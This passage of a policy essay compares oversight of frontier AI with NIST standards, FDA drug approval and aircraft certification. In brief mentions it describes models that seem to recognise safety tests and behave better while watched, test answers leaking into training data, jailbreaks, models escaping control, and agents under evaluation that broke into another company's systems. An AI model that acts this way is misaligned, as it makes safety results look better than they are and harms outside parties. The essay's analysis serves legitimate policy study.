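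A standards laboratory maintains the units that everyone else measures with. The metre, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it. NIST also sells reference materials, including jars of peanut butter with a certified nutrient content. If a food company's laboratory analyses the peanut butter and its result differs from the certificate, something is wrong with its equipment or method. When several laboratories measure identical samples without seeing one another's results, the spread of their results shows how much to trust the method.

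NIST also publishes guidance, which others may adopt or make binding. Locascio gave the example of building codes, which authorities have updated using what NIST learned from investigating collapsed buildings.

The Great Baltimore Fire of February 1904 shows both the value of a standard and the difficulty of getting people to use it. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) recounts that fire companies from Washington arrived by train within hours and found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants, though some other cities' hoses did. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Each manufacturer had patented its own hydrant design, including the threads, partly to protect itself from competitors. That year Albert Merrill, a Bureau employee, found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country.

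According to NIST's *History* (2024), the National Fire Protection Association used the Bureau's data when it adopted a standard coupling in 1905. The association was private, and each city decided for itself whether to buy new hydrants. By 1914 only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns had standard couplings. Ninety years later, only 18 of the 48 largest cities met the standard in full, although about 40 had at least the standard hose connection. Oakland, California, still had non-standard hydrants in 1991, when some of the engines responding to a fire that killed 25 people could not connect to them. The city then replaced its hydrants.

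Insurers and the fire protection association had called for a common hose thread before 1904, with little success, and some cities changed only after a major fire of their own. This history supports having a laboratory ready with good data, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone will follow the laboratory's advice before a disaster.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a more recent example, and it spread faster. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later after holding workshops with companies. It divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024. A company compares what it does in each function with what it should do, and plans how to close the gap. The framework is voluntary for private companies, but President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017. In 2018,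 Ohio gave companies that followed it, or one of several similar frameworks, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

The framework gives people a shared way to discuss and manage risk, but it does not measure how secure a company is. NIST took a similar approach in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which a speaker at the new institute's first workshop called "our touchstone" (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*). Writing such a framework is a different job from testing a particular company's unreleased model.

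### Neutrality and industry's trust

The case for NIST depends heavily on its reputation for neutrality. In its answers to Congress, NIST said that the biotechnology industry trusted it to provide "unbiased measurement services", and AI companies might want the same.

Work on AI could also damage that reputation. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, McBride (2024) argued that if NIST evaluated specific AI systems, competing interests would have a clear incentive to influence the results. He cited an anonymously sourced press report that staff had threatened to resign when Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of safety. They reportedly feared that his links to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe, would compromise the institute's objectivity. McBride still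 thought NIST was probably a good home for the institute.

NIST had been testing named companies' products for years. In its face recognition tests, developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps private and publishes the results under each developer's name. In 2019 it reported that many of the programs produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers kept submitting software anyway, which is good evidence that a government laboratory can publish embarrassing results about an industry and keep its cooperation. Anthropic mentioned the tests briefly in its 2023 post, and American officials could have emphasized them much more.

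Face recognition companies had a commercial reason to take part, because a good NIST ranking helps sell software. An AI developer gains less from a report about whether its model could help build a weapon. Even so, the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praising the institute's "wide expertise". Raimondo told the network that November that industry had "pushed for and supported" the institutes.

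Industry support is useful, but it's weak evidence that the public is getting a good examiner. Fire hydrant manufacturers had benefited from incompatible threads, and groups representing insurers and fire protection specialists pressed for a common thread.

### No power to punish

Kelly said the institute was not a regulator because it had to be nimble in such a new field. Companies may also speak more freely to a laboratory that cannot fine them. The disadvantage is that people can ignore the laboratory's good advice, as they did for a century with fire hydrants.

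Raimondo seemed to want more than advice. In the speech where she called the institute "not a regulator", she also said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." NIST certifies what is in a jar of peanut butter, but it doesn't decide whether a shop may sell peanut butter. Under Raimondo's rule, someone would have had to certify models and stop the release of uncertified ones. No federal body had that job for frontier models until Washington began its pre-release reviews in 2026.

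### Measuring a dangerous capability

It is easy to check whether a hose screws onto a hydrant, and the dimensions chosen in 1905 were still the standard in 2004. Dangerous capabilities have no equally settled definition. In Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025), an interviewer asked Knight, a former adviser at the institute, to define "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She warned that "everyone disagrees about all of these terms".

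Suppose testers ask a model 200 questions about handling viruses, and it answers 80% of them correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions they might have asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The model's true rate is then probably between 74% and 86%. Using 800 questions would halve the margin of error.

Adding more questions, however, would never show whether a model with that score could help an amateur make a weapon. This is a problem of validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The problem hardly arises in face recognition, because NIST knows which photographs show the same person and a false match is itself the error that matters. AI researchers can reduce the problem by giving volunteers a harmless laboratory task, some with a model's help and some without. Such trials are slow and expensive,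 and the harmless task may be easier than the dangerous one.

The result also depends on the testers' skill. A model may do much better with clearer instructions or with access to other software, so a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Knight described how the answers to a test can leak into the training data of later models, which may then do well on that test but badly on a new one with similar questions.

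Some models may behave differently because they recognise a test, whereas a metal bar stays the same length whether or not anyone is measuring it. Regulators met a simpler version in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

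Keeping test questions secret would help with both leaks and recognition, but it conflicts with NIST's usual openness. The speaker at the institute's first workshop said that the solution to AI safety "cannot be secret", because open knowledge of safety creates trust. In face recognition, NIST publishes the method and keeps the photographs secret, which is a sensible compromise. Outsiders then have to take more of the result on trust, so the agency's neutrality matters even more.

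NIST's officials acknowledged that these problems were unsolved. Another speaker at that workshop talked of "building and maturing a new measurement science for trustworthy AI" (NIST, 2023). Kelly was more direct at a conference in December 2024. *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux, US official says* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) reports her saying that it was difficult to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't".

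This is a fair defence of giving the work to NIST. A lack of good tests is a reason to pay somebody to develop them, and NIST has developed many kinds of measurement from scratch. But its work on clocks and weights doesn't indicate how long AI tests will take to develop.

### The first institutes as a precedent

Raimondo's speech at Bletchley Park also suggests a much more recent precedent, the British institute that Sunak had announced six days earlier. In a single sentence she welcomed that institute and said that the United States would create "its own AI Safety Institute". Knight recalled that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the speech, had not directly mentioned an institute, and she dated the American decision to the time of the summit. NIST would have worked on AI testing under the order anyway, but the British example probably influenced the American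 institute's name and timing.

Other governments followed the first two. Knight said they set up institutes "as they saw what the U.S. and the UK were doing", and also to advance AI safety in their own countries. When Japan opened its institute in February 2024, the British one had published no test results and the American one had only just got a director, so there was evidence that a government could set up an institute quickly but not yet that an institute made people safer.

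Joining an international group soon became a reason in itself to set up an institute. When Raimondo signed a partnership with Britain in April 2024, she predicted a "global network" of government-backed scientific institutions (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). The following month, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. In it, they praised their work to create or expand public institutions, including AI safety institutes, and committed to cooperation between those institutions. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country would work towards its own institute and take part in the network.

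Canada had set aside C$50 million for an institute in its budget that April. Singapore gave the title to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing university research centre it had funded since 2022. By November, Raimondo could say the network had ten members. A little over a year earlier, no government had a major programme on the science of AI safety.

Hose couplings help to explain why governments copied institutes that had produced so few results. A city gains from using the same thread as its neighbours even if another thread would work just as well. Similarly, a country without an institute had nobody obvious to send to the meetings where others would agree on tests. In his conversation with Kelly, Allen said that Europe could demand a safety score of 10 and the United States could accept 5, but a company would face much less work if both measured the scores in the same way.

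The copies differed. South Korea passed a law due to take effect in 2026. Knight expected the country's institute to evaluate models under that law and leave enforcement to others, which would make the institute part of a regulatory system.

The network's first joint project resembled the work of standards laboratories. In 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, for its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

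## Drug approval and the "FDA for AI"

NIST can publish an embarrassing test result, but unlike the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it can't keep a product off the market. The FDA requires premarket approval, so no company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the agency accepts the evidence for it. People who thought a testing institute was too weak often asked for "an FDA for AI".

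The phrase "FDA for AI" is older than ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, traces such proposals back to 2017 in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The best-known comparison to the FDA came from Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who also wanted a CERN for AI. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that Senator John Kennedy asked all three which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Marcus first proposed "a safety review like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy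 was not sure he agreed, but called the idea "a good one".

Marcus gave other senators more detail. A developer would have to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would review the case. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus wanted to stop deployment on a huge scale without outside review, but not research. He also said he was no expert on agencies and that the FDA was probably only part of the answer.

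Altman also wanted licences, but his agency would require them only for projects above a certain level of capability, and could revoke them. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant systems much more powerful than the models of the day. ChatGPT would therefore probably not have needed a licence from Altman's agency, though it would have needed the review Marcus proposed. OpenAI's proposal for an international inspectorate, published six days later, also exempted existing products.

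Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, mostly through existing agencies. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that for every success in government regulation he could think of five failures, including at the FDA, and that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough scientists. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead.

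Blumenthal also raised a milder idea, drawn from the FDA's work on food. Independent laboratories could give AI models something like nutrition labels, showing what went into them and how far to trust them. Altman and Marcus both liked this. Labels inform buyers without keeping products off the market, which is much closer to what the AI safety institutes went on to do.

### A tester that would not certify

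Six months after the hearing, Britain launched an institute that had none of the FDA's powers and declined to certify any system as safe. The UK government specified in the founding paper's definitions that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

Ministers had a good reason not to certify models. The paper admitted that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model could do or show that its safeguards worked, and an official who is unsure of either can't honestly sign a certificate. Refusing to certify also stopped companies from advertising government approval of products that the institute had only partly examined.

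The disadvantage was that a bad result had no automatic consequence. Even if the institute found that a model could help someone make a weapon, the company could still release it.

### How a drug reaches the market

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies, to learn how toxic a compound is and what dose might be reasonable. It then asks to test the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop it. Three phases of trials usually follow:

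| Phase | Typical number of participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Which doses are safe? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it do better than a placebo or an existing treatment? |

Each drug has to treat a defined disease, and the company and the FDA agree in advance on an endpoint, the measurement used to judge whether the drug works. For a cancer drug, this might be how long patients live. If that would take too long to measure, the agency may accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour.

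Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989 a large trial found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI in a way similar to FDA drug approval. According to the paper, the company submits its results after the trials, and a team of FDA experts takes 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug. The reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks for people with that disease, so they can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

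The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval because even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that no one in a 3,000-person trial has it is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. The agency therefore collects reports from doctors and companies and searches health records for patterns. AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale, although the agency can still seek recalls and large fines.

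### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but hadn't tested whether the liquid was poisonous, and no law required it to. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. The rest killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The agency could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

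Congress had been considering a stronger drug law for years, and it passed one in 1938. The law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women outside the United States took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the American application, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. As a student she had helped investigate the sulfanilamide poisonings. Salvador cites an FDA count of 17 affected births in the United States, some of them because the company had given doctors samples to try on patients while it waited for approval.

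In 1962 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug application, tightened control over trials, and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative and had been kept off the market by Kelsey under the old safety rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for stricter drug laws since 1959, mainly because of high prices, and the thalidomide disaster gave his bill the support it had lacked.

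This history is discouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate AI before a catastrophe. Both times, lawmakers already had a bill but passed it only after children had died or been born with severe disabilities. Advocates take this history as a warning. AI Now quotes the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who wanted to use the FDA's history "as an opportunity to avoid repeating that history". Salvador compares the present with the quiet before the sulfanilamide deaths.

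### What the veto does

The FDA model appeals mainly because it requires the maker to prove its product safe. Under most consumer law, an injured person or an official has to show that a product did harm, usually after many people have bought it. AI Now says that in AI, proving harm often falls to journalists, whistleblowers and under-resourced regulators, and that rich companies can treat the fines as a running cost.

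The FDA can insist on proof because it can refuse approval, and without approval a company earns nothing from years of research. Companies also know they will submit other drugs later, so they have reason not to mislead the reviewers. Neither pressure applies to a company dealing with the British institute.

The FDA's veto also makes companies produce knowledge they might not otherwise pay for. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. By the FDA's own rough figures, 70% of drugs that enter phase 1 go on to phase 2, a third of those reach phase 3, and a little over a quarter of those get past phase 3, so about 6% make it through all three. Companies drop most of the failures themselves when the results disappoint, partly because they can predict what the reviewers would say.

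An AI safety institute runs its own tests at public expense, whereas the FDA mostly leaves drug companies to run and pay for the experiments and concentrates on checking their design and results. AI Now contrasts the FDA's approach with the red teaming that AI companies prefer, in which the company chooses the tests and the measures of success. A government that copied the drug system might need fewer testers than the British institute employs, but it would need many more reviewers and a law giving them authority.

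### A product with no disease, dose or endpoint

FDA approval depends on a narrow question, such as whether a given dose of a drug helps adults with a particular disease. No part of that question fits a general-purpose AI model, which can write a school essay, look for flaws in a bank's software and advise someone about chest pain. AI Now thinks it may be impossible to identify all the harms of such a system in advance. Its makers also seldom promise anything specific enough for a regulator to check.

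Although the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, doctors may prescribe it for others, and they do so in roughly a fifth of American prescriptions. A trained doctor still makes each decision, and AI Now stresses that doctors and insurers give patients extra protection by declining to recommend or pay for a poor drug. Most chatbot users have no one to screen the product for them in this way.

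A dose is also hard to define for an AI model. One person may ask it a single question, while another connects it to the internet and runs thousands of copies for days. At the Senate hearing, Marcus said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. An outside developer had built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus cited Auto-GPT as a reason for outside review, but reviewers examining ChatGPT before its launch could not have tested software that did not yet exist.

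A score on a dangerous-capability test resembles a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. The heart drugs show how badly a surrogate can mislead, even in a field with good data on deaths. AI testers can seldom check their scores against the real outcome, because that would mean waiting for an event such as a biological attack.

Patients in a trial also don't try to make the drug hurt them, whereas users of AI models work hard to find jailbreaks, and anyone who finds one can publish it for everyone. A low failure rate among cooperative volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to failures a week after release. Even if no one is trying to cause failures, a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests will appear about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

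Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, so a regulator can ask whether the drug is worthwhile for that patient. When an attacker uses an AI model in a cyberattack, the victims get no benefit from the model. AI Now makes a similar point about employers, banks and police forces that use AI to make decisions about people who may not know it is being used.

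Finally, an untested drug is harmless in storage, but a model can do damage before its developer sells it, if someone steals a copy or the developer's own staff use it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still under evaluation, so a rule about sales would not have applied to them.

### How advocates reply

AI Now proposes focusing review on products with specific uses. A product that reads X-rays, for example, has a disease to detect and an endpoint to measure, and the FDA already reviews AI medical devices of this kind. Developers of the underlying models would have to document the models and their training data so that regulators could judge the finished products. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for regulating the models themselves. It takes no position on whether the United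 States needs a new AI agency.

This is sensible advice for hospitals and banks, but it leaves out much of what the safety institutes study. When a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, there is no specific application that anyone could have reviewed beforehand, and a model that escapes its developer's control has no intended use. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, looks for lessons for general-purpose models too. It particularly praises the way the FDA follows a product from before its design until after it is on the market.

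Salvador has the most detailed plan. Any model that would need more than a set amount of computation to train would have to go through four stages:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow and shows that it can protect the model from thieves. The regulator then decides whether training may begin.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer proposes an experiment to test each one.
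3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions on which the developer may release it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Although he begins with the history of drug law, he takes most of this procedure from aircraft certification. Requiring approval before training deals with theft better than a drug-style rule would. His list of requirements addresses the missing endpoint, since a regulator could ask for separate evidence about each danger without first deciding what the model is for. Such a list might start with two thresholds Altman had suggested at the Senate hearing, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents.

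A list like that would resemble the safety rule of 1938 more than the efficacy rule of 1962. AI Now would consider this a mistake, because a regulator can't decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefits. AI Now's argument is right in principle, but nobody could add up the benefits of a general-purpose model in time for a decision. A regulator that only prohibited certain dangers could at least complete its task.

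Salvador acknowledges that companies might use unapproved models internally, that regulators might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, and that researchers might not find reliable experiments to test them. He also warns that the computation threshold might cover the wrong models and that the approval process might slow American companies down. Better evaluation methods are therefore among his most urgent recommendations, which is a good argument for having a testing institute first.

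Some advocates would reverse the order and use the law to create the science, as Kapczynski's account of the FDA suggests happened with drugs. But when Congress demanded "substantial evidence" in 1962, it knew that a method for producing it existed, because British researchers had tested streptomycin against tuberculosis in a randomised trial in 1948. A strict AI law passed in 2023 would have required evidence that nobody knew how to produce, so the regulator would have had to refuse every application or accept poor tests.

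The simplest reply is that voluntary promises don't hold. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that companies have already broken some of theirs, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute: "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

### The cost of waiting

Opponents of an FDA for AI mostly object to the delay. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation" in a 2023 article that AI Now quotes. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* repeated the argument after President Trump took office and praised him for treating AI as an opportunity to seize.

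The history of drug regulation gives some support to critics of an approval system for AI. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half. Many of the lost drugs may have been useless, but delaying a good one can also lead to deaths, and the patients who would have benefited rarely know it. A regulator gets much more blame for a drug that kills people than for one that arrives late, so it has a reason to be too cautious.

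Approval requirements can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Altman told the senators that OpenAI could handle a burden that a smaller company couldn't. AI Now acknowledges that the FDA's hurdles reduce competition, and also worries about the agency's funding. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund reviews, and the FDA has to account to them for its budget. AI companies would probably get a similar arrangement, since few legislatures would want to pay for so many expert reviewers.

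### "Just like an FDA drug"

The Trump administration first removed what little oversight there was. It changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* relayed a report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not be able to block it.

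On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order for AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. He said companies would release these models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported the interview the same day.

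Hassett's comparison was narrower than Marcus's. He was worried about attacks on American businesses and the government, and he did not suggest weighing benefits against harms. But he kept the main justification for the comparison, that a product must be proven safe before it is released.

The former AI safety institute, now called CAISI, was likely to do much of the testing. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed 40 evaluations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, counted about 30 staff at CAISI and $30 million in funding since 2024. The FDA's budget for 2024 alone was $7.2 billion, though that also covers oversight of food, cosmetics and medical devices. Blumenthal's warning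 about scientists running circles around the regulator seems to apply to CAISI.

### The order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. According to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative website NewsBusters, quotes White House AI adviser David Sacks responding to fears that the policy could become an "FDA for AI". Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime and applies only to models with a major new level of cyber capability, not to every update.

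The order set up a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some companies had wanted 14. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

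The FDA has at most 30 days to decide whether a company may give a new drug to its first few dozen volunteers. That is half the time the agency had under the 1938 law. The FDA could say no in both cases, but the order gave the government no power to refuse a release, so Hassett's comparison stopped describing the policy less than a month after he made it.

Some supporters of mandatory review still approved of part of the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises it for requiring a government benchmark that would show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. A related article in Just Security specifies that the benchmark is for cybersecurity, and criticizes the administration for being unwilling to make review binding. A benchmark for one kind of danger would be the closest American AI policy had come to an agreed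 endpoint. It would be a surrogate endpoint, with all the weaknesses of one, but companies could know what the government was measuring.

Sacks overstated what the order ruled out. Under the clause that the NYU centre quotes, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Officials therefore can't use the order to create a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from blocking a model under another law, as they did ten days later.

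### Export controls as a veto

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) recounts how the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June. One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the model. Americans lost access too, presumably in part because a company that sells to the public online can't easily tell which customers are foreign.

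The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A Harvard Law Review essay finds that these rules fit poorly. The department could have argued that letting a foreigner use the model was an export, but it says itself that sensitive answers are not released merely because someone could obtain them. It could instead have tried to add the model to the list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

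Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't think this process should become "the long-term default", but considered it the best way to get wider access approved.

Several commentators concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, calls the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary system of preapproval. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but took its treatment of OpenAI as evidence of an industry-wide policy. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing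 System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

Congress had passed no licensing law, which counts against this conclusion. Another Just Security article argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop it if it tried. That may be right, but a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer that sells to the government and needs its goodwill may prefer to wait a few weeks rather than sue. The veto was real in the sense that, after June, an American company would have been rash to release a frontier model over the administration's objection.

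The government's action lacked the rest of the FDA model. A drug company knows before its main trials what it will have to show and roughly when it will get an answer. Since 2007, the FDA has had to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. The government acted when Anthropic's models were already on the market, and it had set no standard for them to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of licensing, "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", while noting that Anthropic thought governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. Companies do not learn from such a veto what evidence to produce, so it lacks the benefit that Kapczynski sees in drug approval.

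The June episode showed that hosted models are easier to recall than medicines. In 1937 the FDA needed almost its entire field staff to track down bottles of sulfanilamide, whereas Anthropic could switch off access to models on its own computers. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The government could not have recalled an open-source model in this way.

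The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In November, The Information reported that officials still would not release information about it. Outsiders could not see what the government tested for or what result would lead it to object.

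## Aviation certification and accident investigation

Two days before the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let officials block dangerous releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and proposed modelling its regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before it can carry passengers.

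Aviation provides three separate precedents. A regulator certifies each aircraft design before it enters service. Pilots and airlines report incidents, including near misses. After a crash, investigators independent of the regulator establish the cause. A country could copy any one of these for AI without the others.

### Who cited aviation

Governments made little use of aviation to justify the first institutes. In its 2023 founding paper, the UK government suggested that its institute could help the public report harms from AI and companies disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety. It noted that several of these ideas had parallels in "cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety". It left out aviation, although Britain has had a government air accident investigator since 1915.

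Elizabeth Kelly cited aircraft rules in 2024, but not as a model for the American institute. People designing international bodies used aviation more directly. Guterres had named the International Civil Aviation Organization as a possible model. Trager and colleagues drew on it in 2023 for their plan to certify national AI regulators, because it audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines.

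Researchers have since cited aviation's whole system of oversight. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting have made information in aviation and clinical trials more reliable than private incentives would have. Interest in accident investigation grew after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents in September of that year.

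### What a type certificate requires

Type certification is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets airworthiness standards. The manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which rules apply, including special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover. For each rule, it proposes how to show compliance, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. It then does this work and submits the results. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft before the agency issues a certificate. Certifying a new airliner usually takes five to nine years. Afterwards, the FAA can order changes to every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

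The strictest rule concerns failures that could destroy the aircraft. No single fault may cause one, and the manufacturer must show that each such failure condition is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from experience with earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators then assumed that an airliner might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance among them:

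one in a million × 1/10 ÷ 100 = one in a billion

Engineers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours before it is sold, so they base the case for its safety on what they know about its parts. They know from physics how metal weakens under repeated stress, and from service records how often a pump or a sensor fails. They also add backup systems. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion.

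That calculation is correct only if the systems are independent. In 1989 an engine broke up on a United Airlines DC-10 and sent metal through the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crash landing killed 112 people.

Engineers' estimates are also less reliable for new technology. Boeing calculated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. It happened twice in two weeks in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. That was at least 200 times the predicted rate, even though Boeing had decades of experience and a regulator checked its work.

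AI developers have much less to build an argument from, because they have no theory that predicts a model's misbehaviour from its components, and they usually replace a model before it has a long service record. Copies of a model do not fail independently, since a prompt that fools one will usually fool the others. A different model could act as a monitor, but it may share some weaknesses if its developers trained it on similar data.

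Aircraft software is a closer comparison to AI than hydraulics. Software doesn't wear out, and regulators do not rely on a failure probability for it. They expect developers to trace the code to written requirements and to test it most thoroughly where a bug could bring down the aircraft. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can trace each of them to a requirement.

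### Three million trials

A regulator without such an argument has to rely on testing, which is an expensive way to establish that a failure is rare. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of failing dangerously in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that testers see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they want to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, they need enough failure-free trials that a model with exactly that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

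(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999, or about 3,000,000

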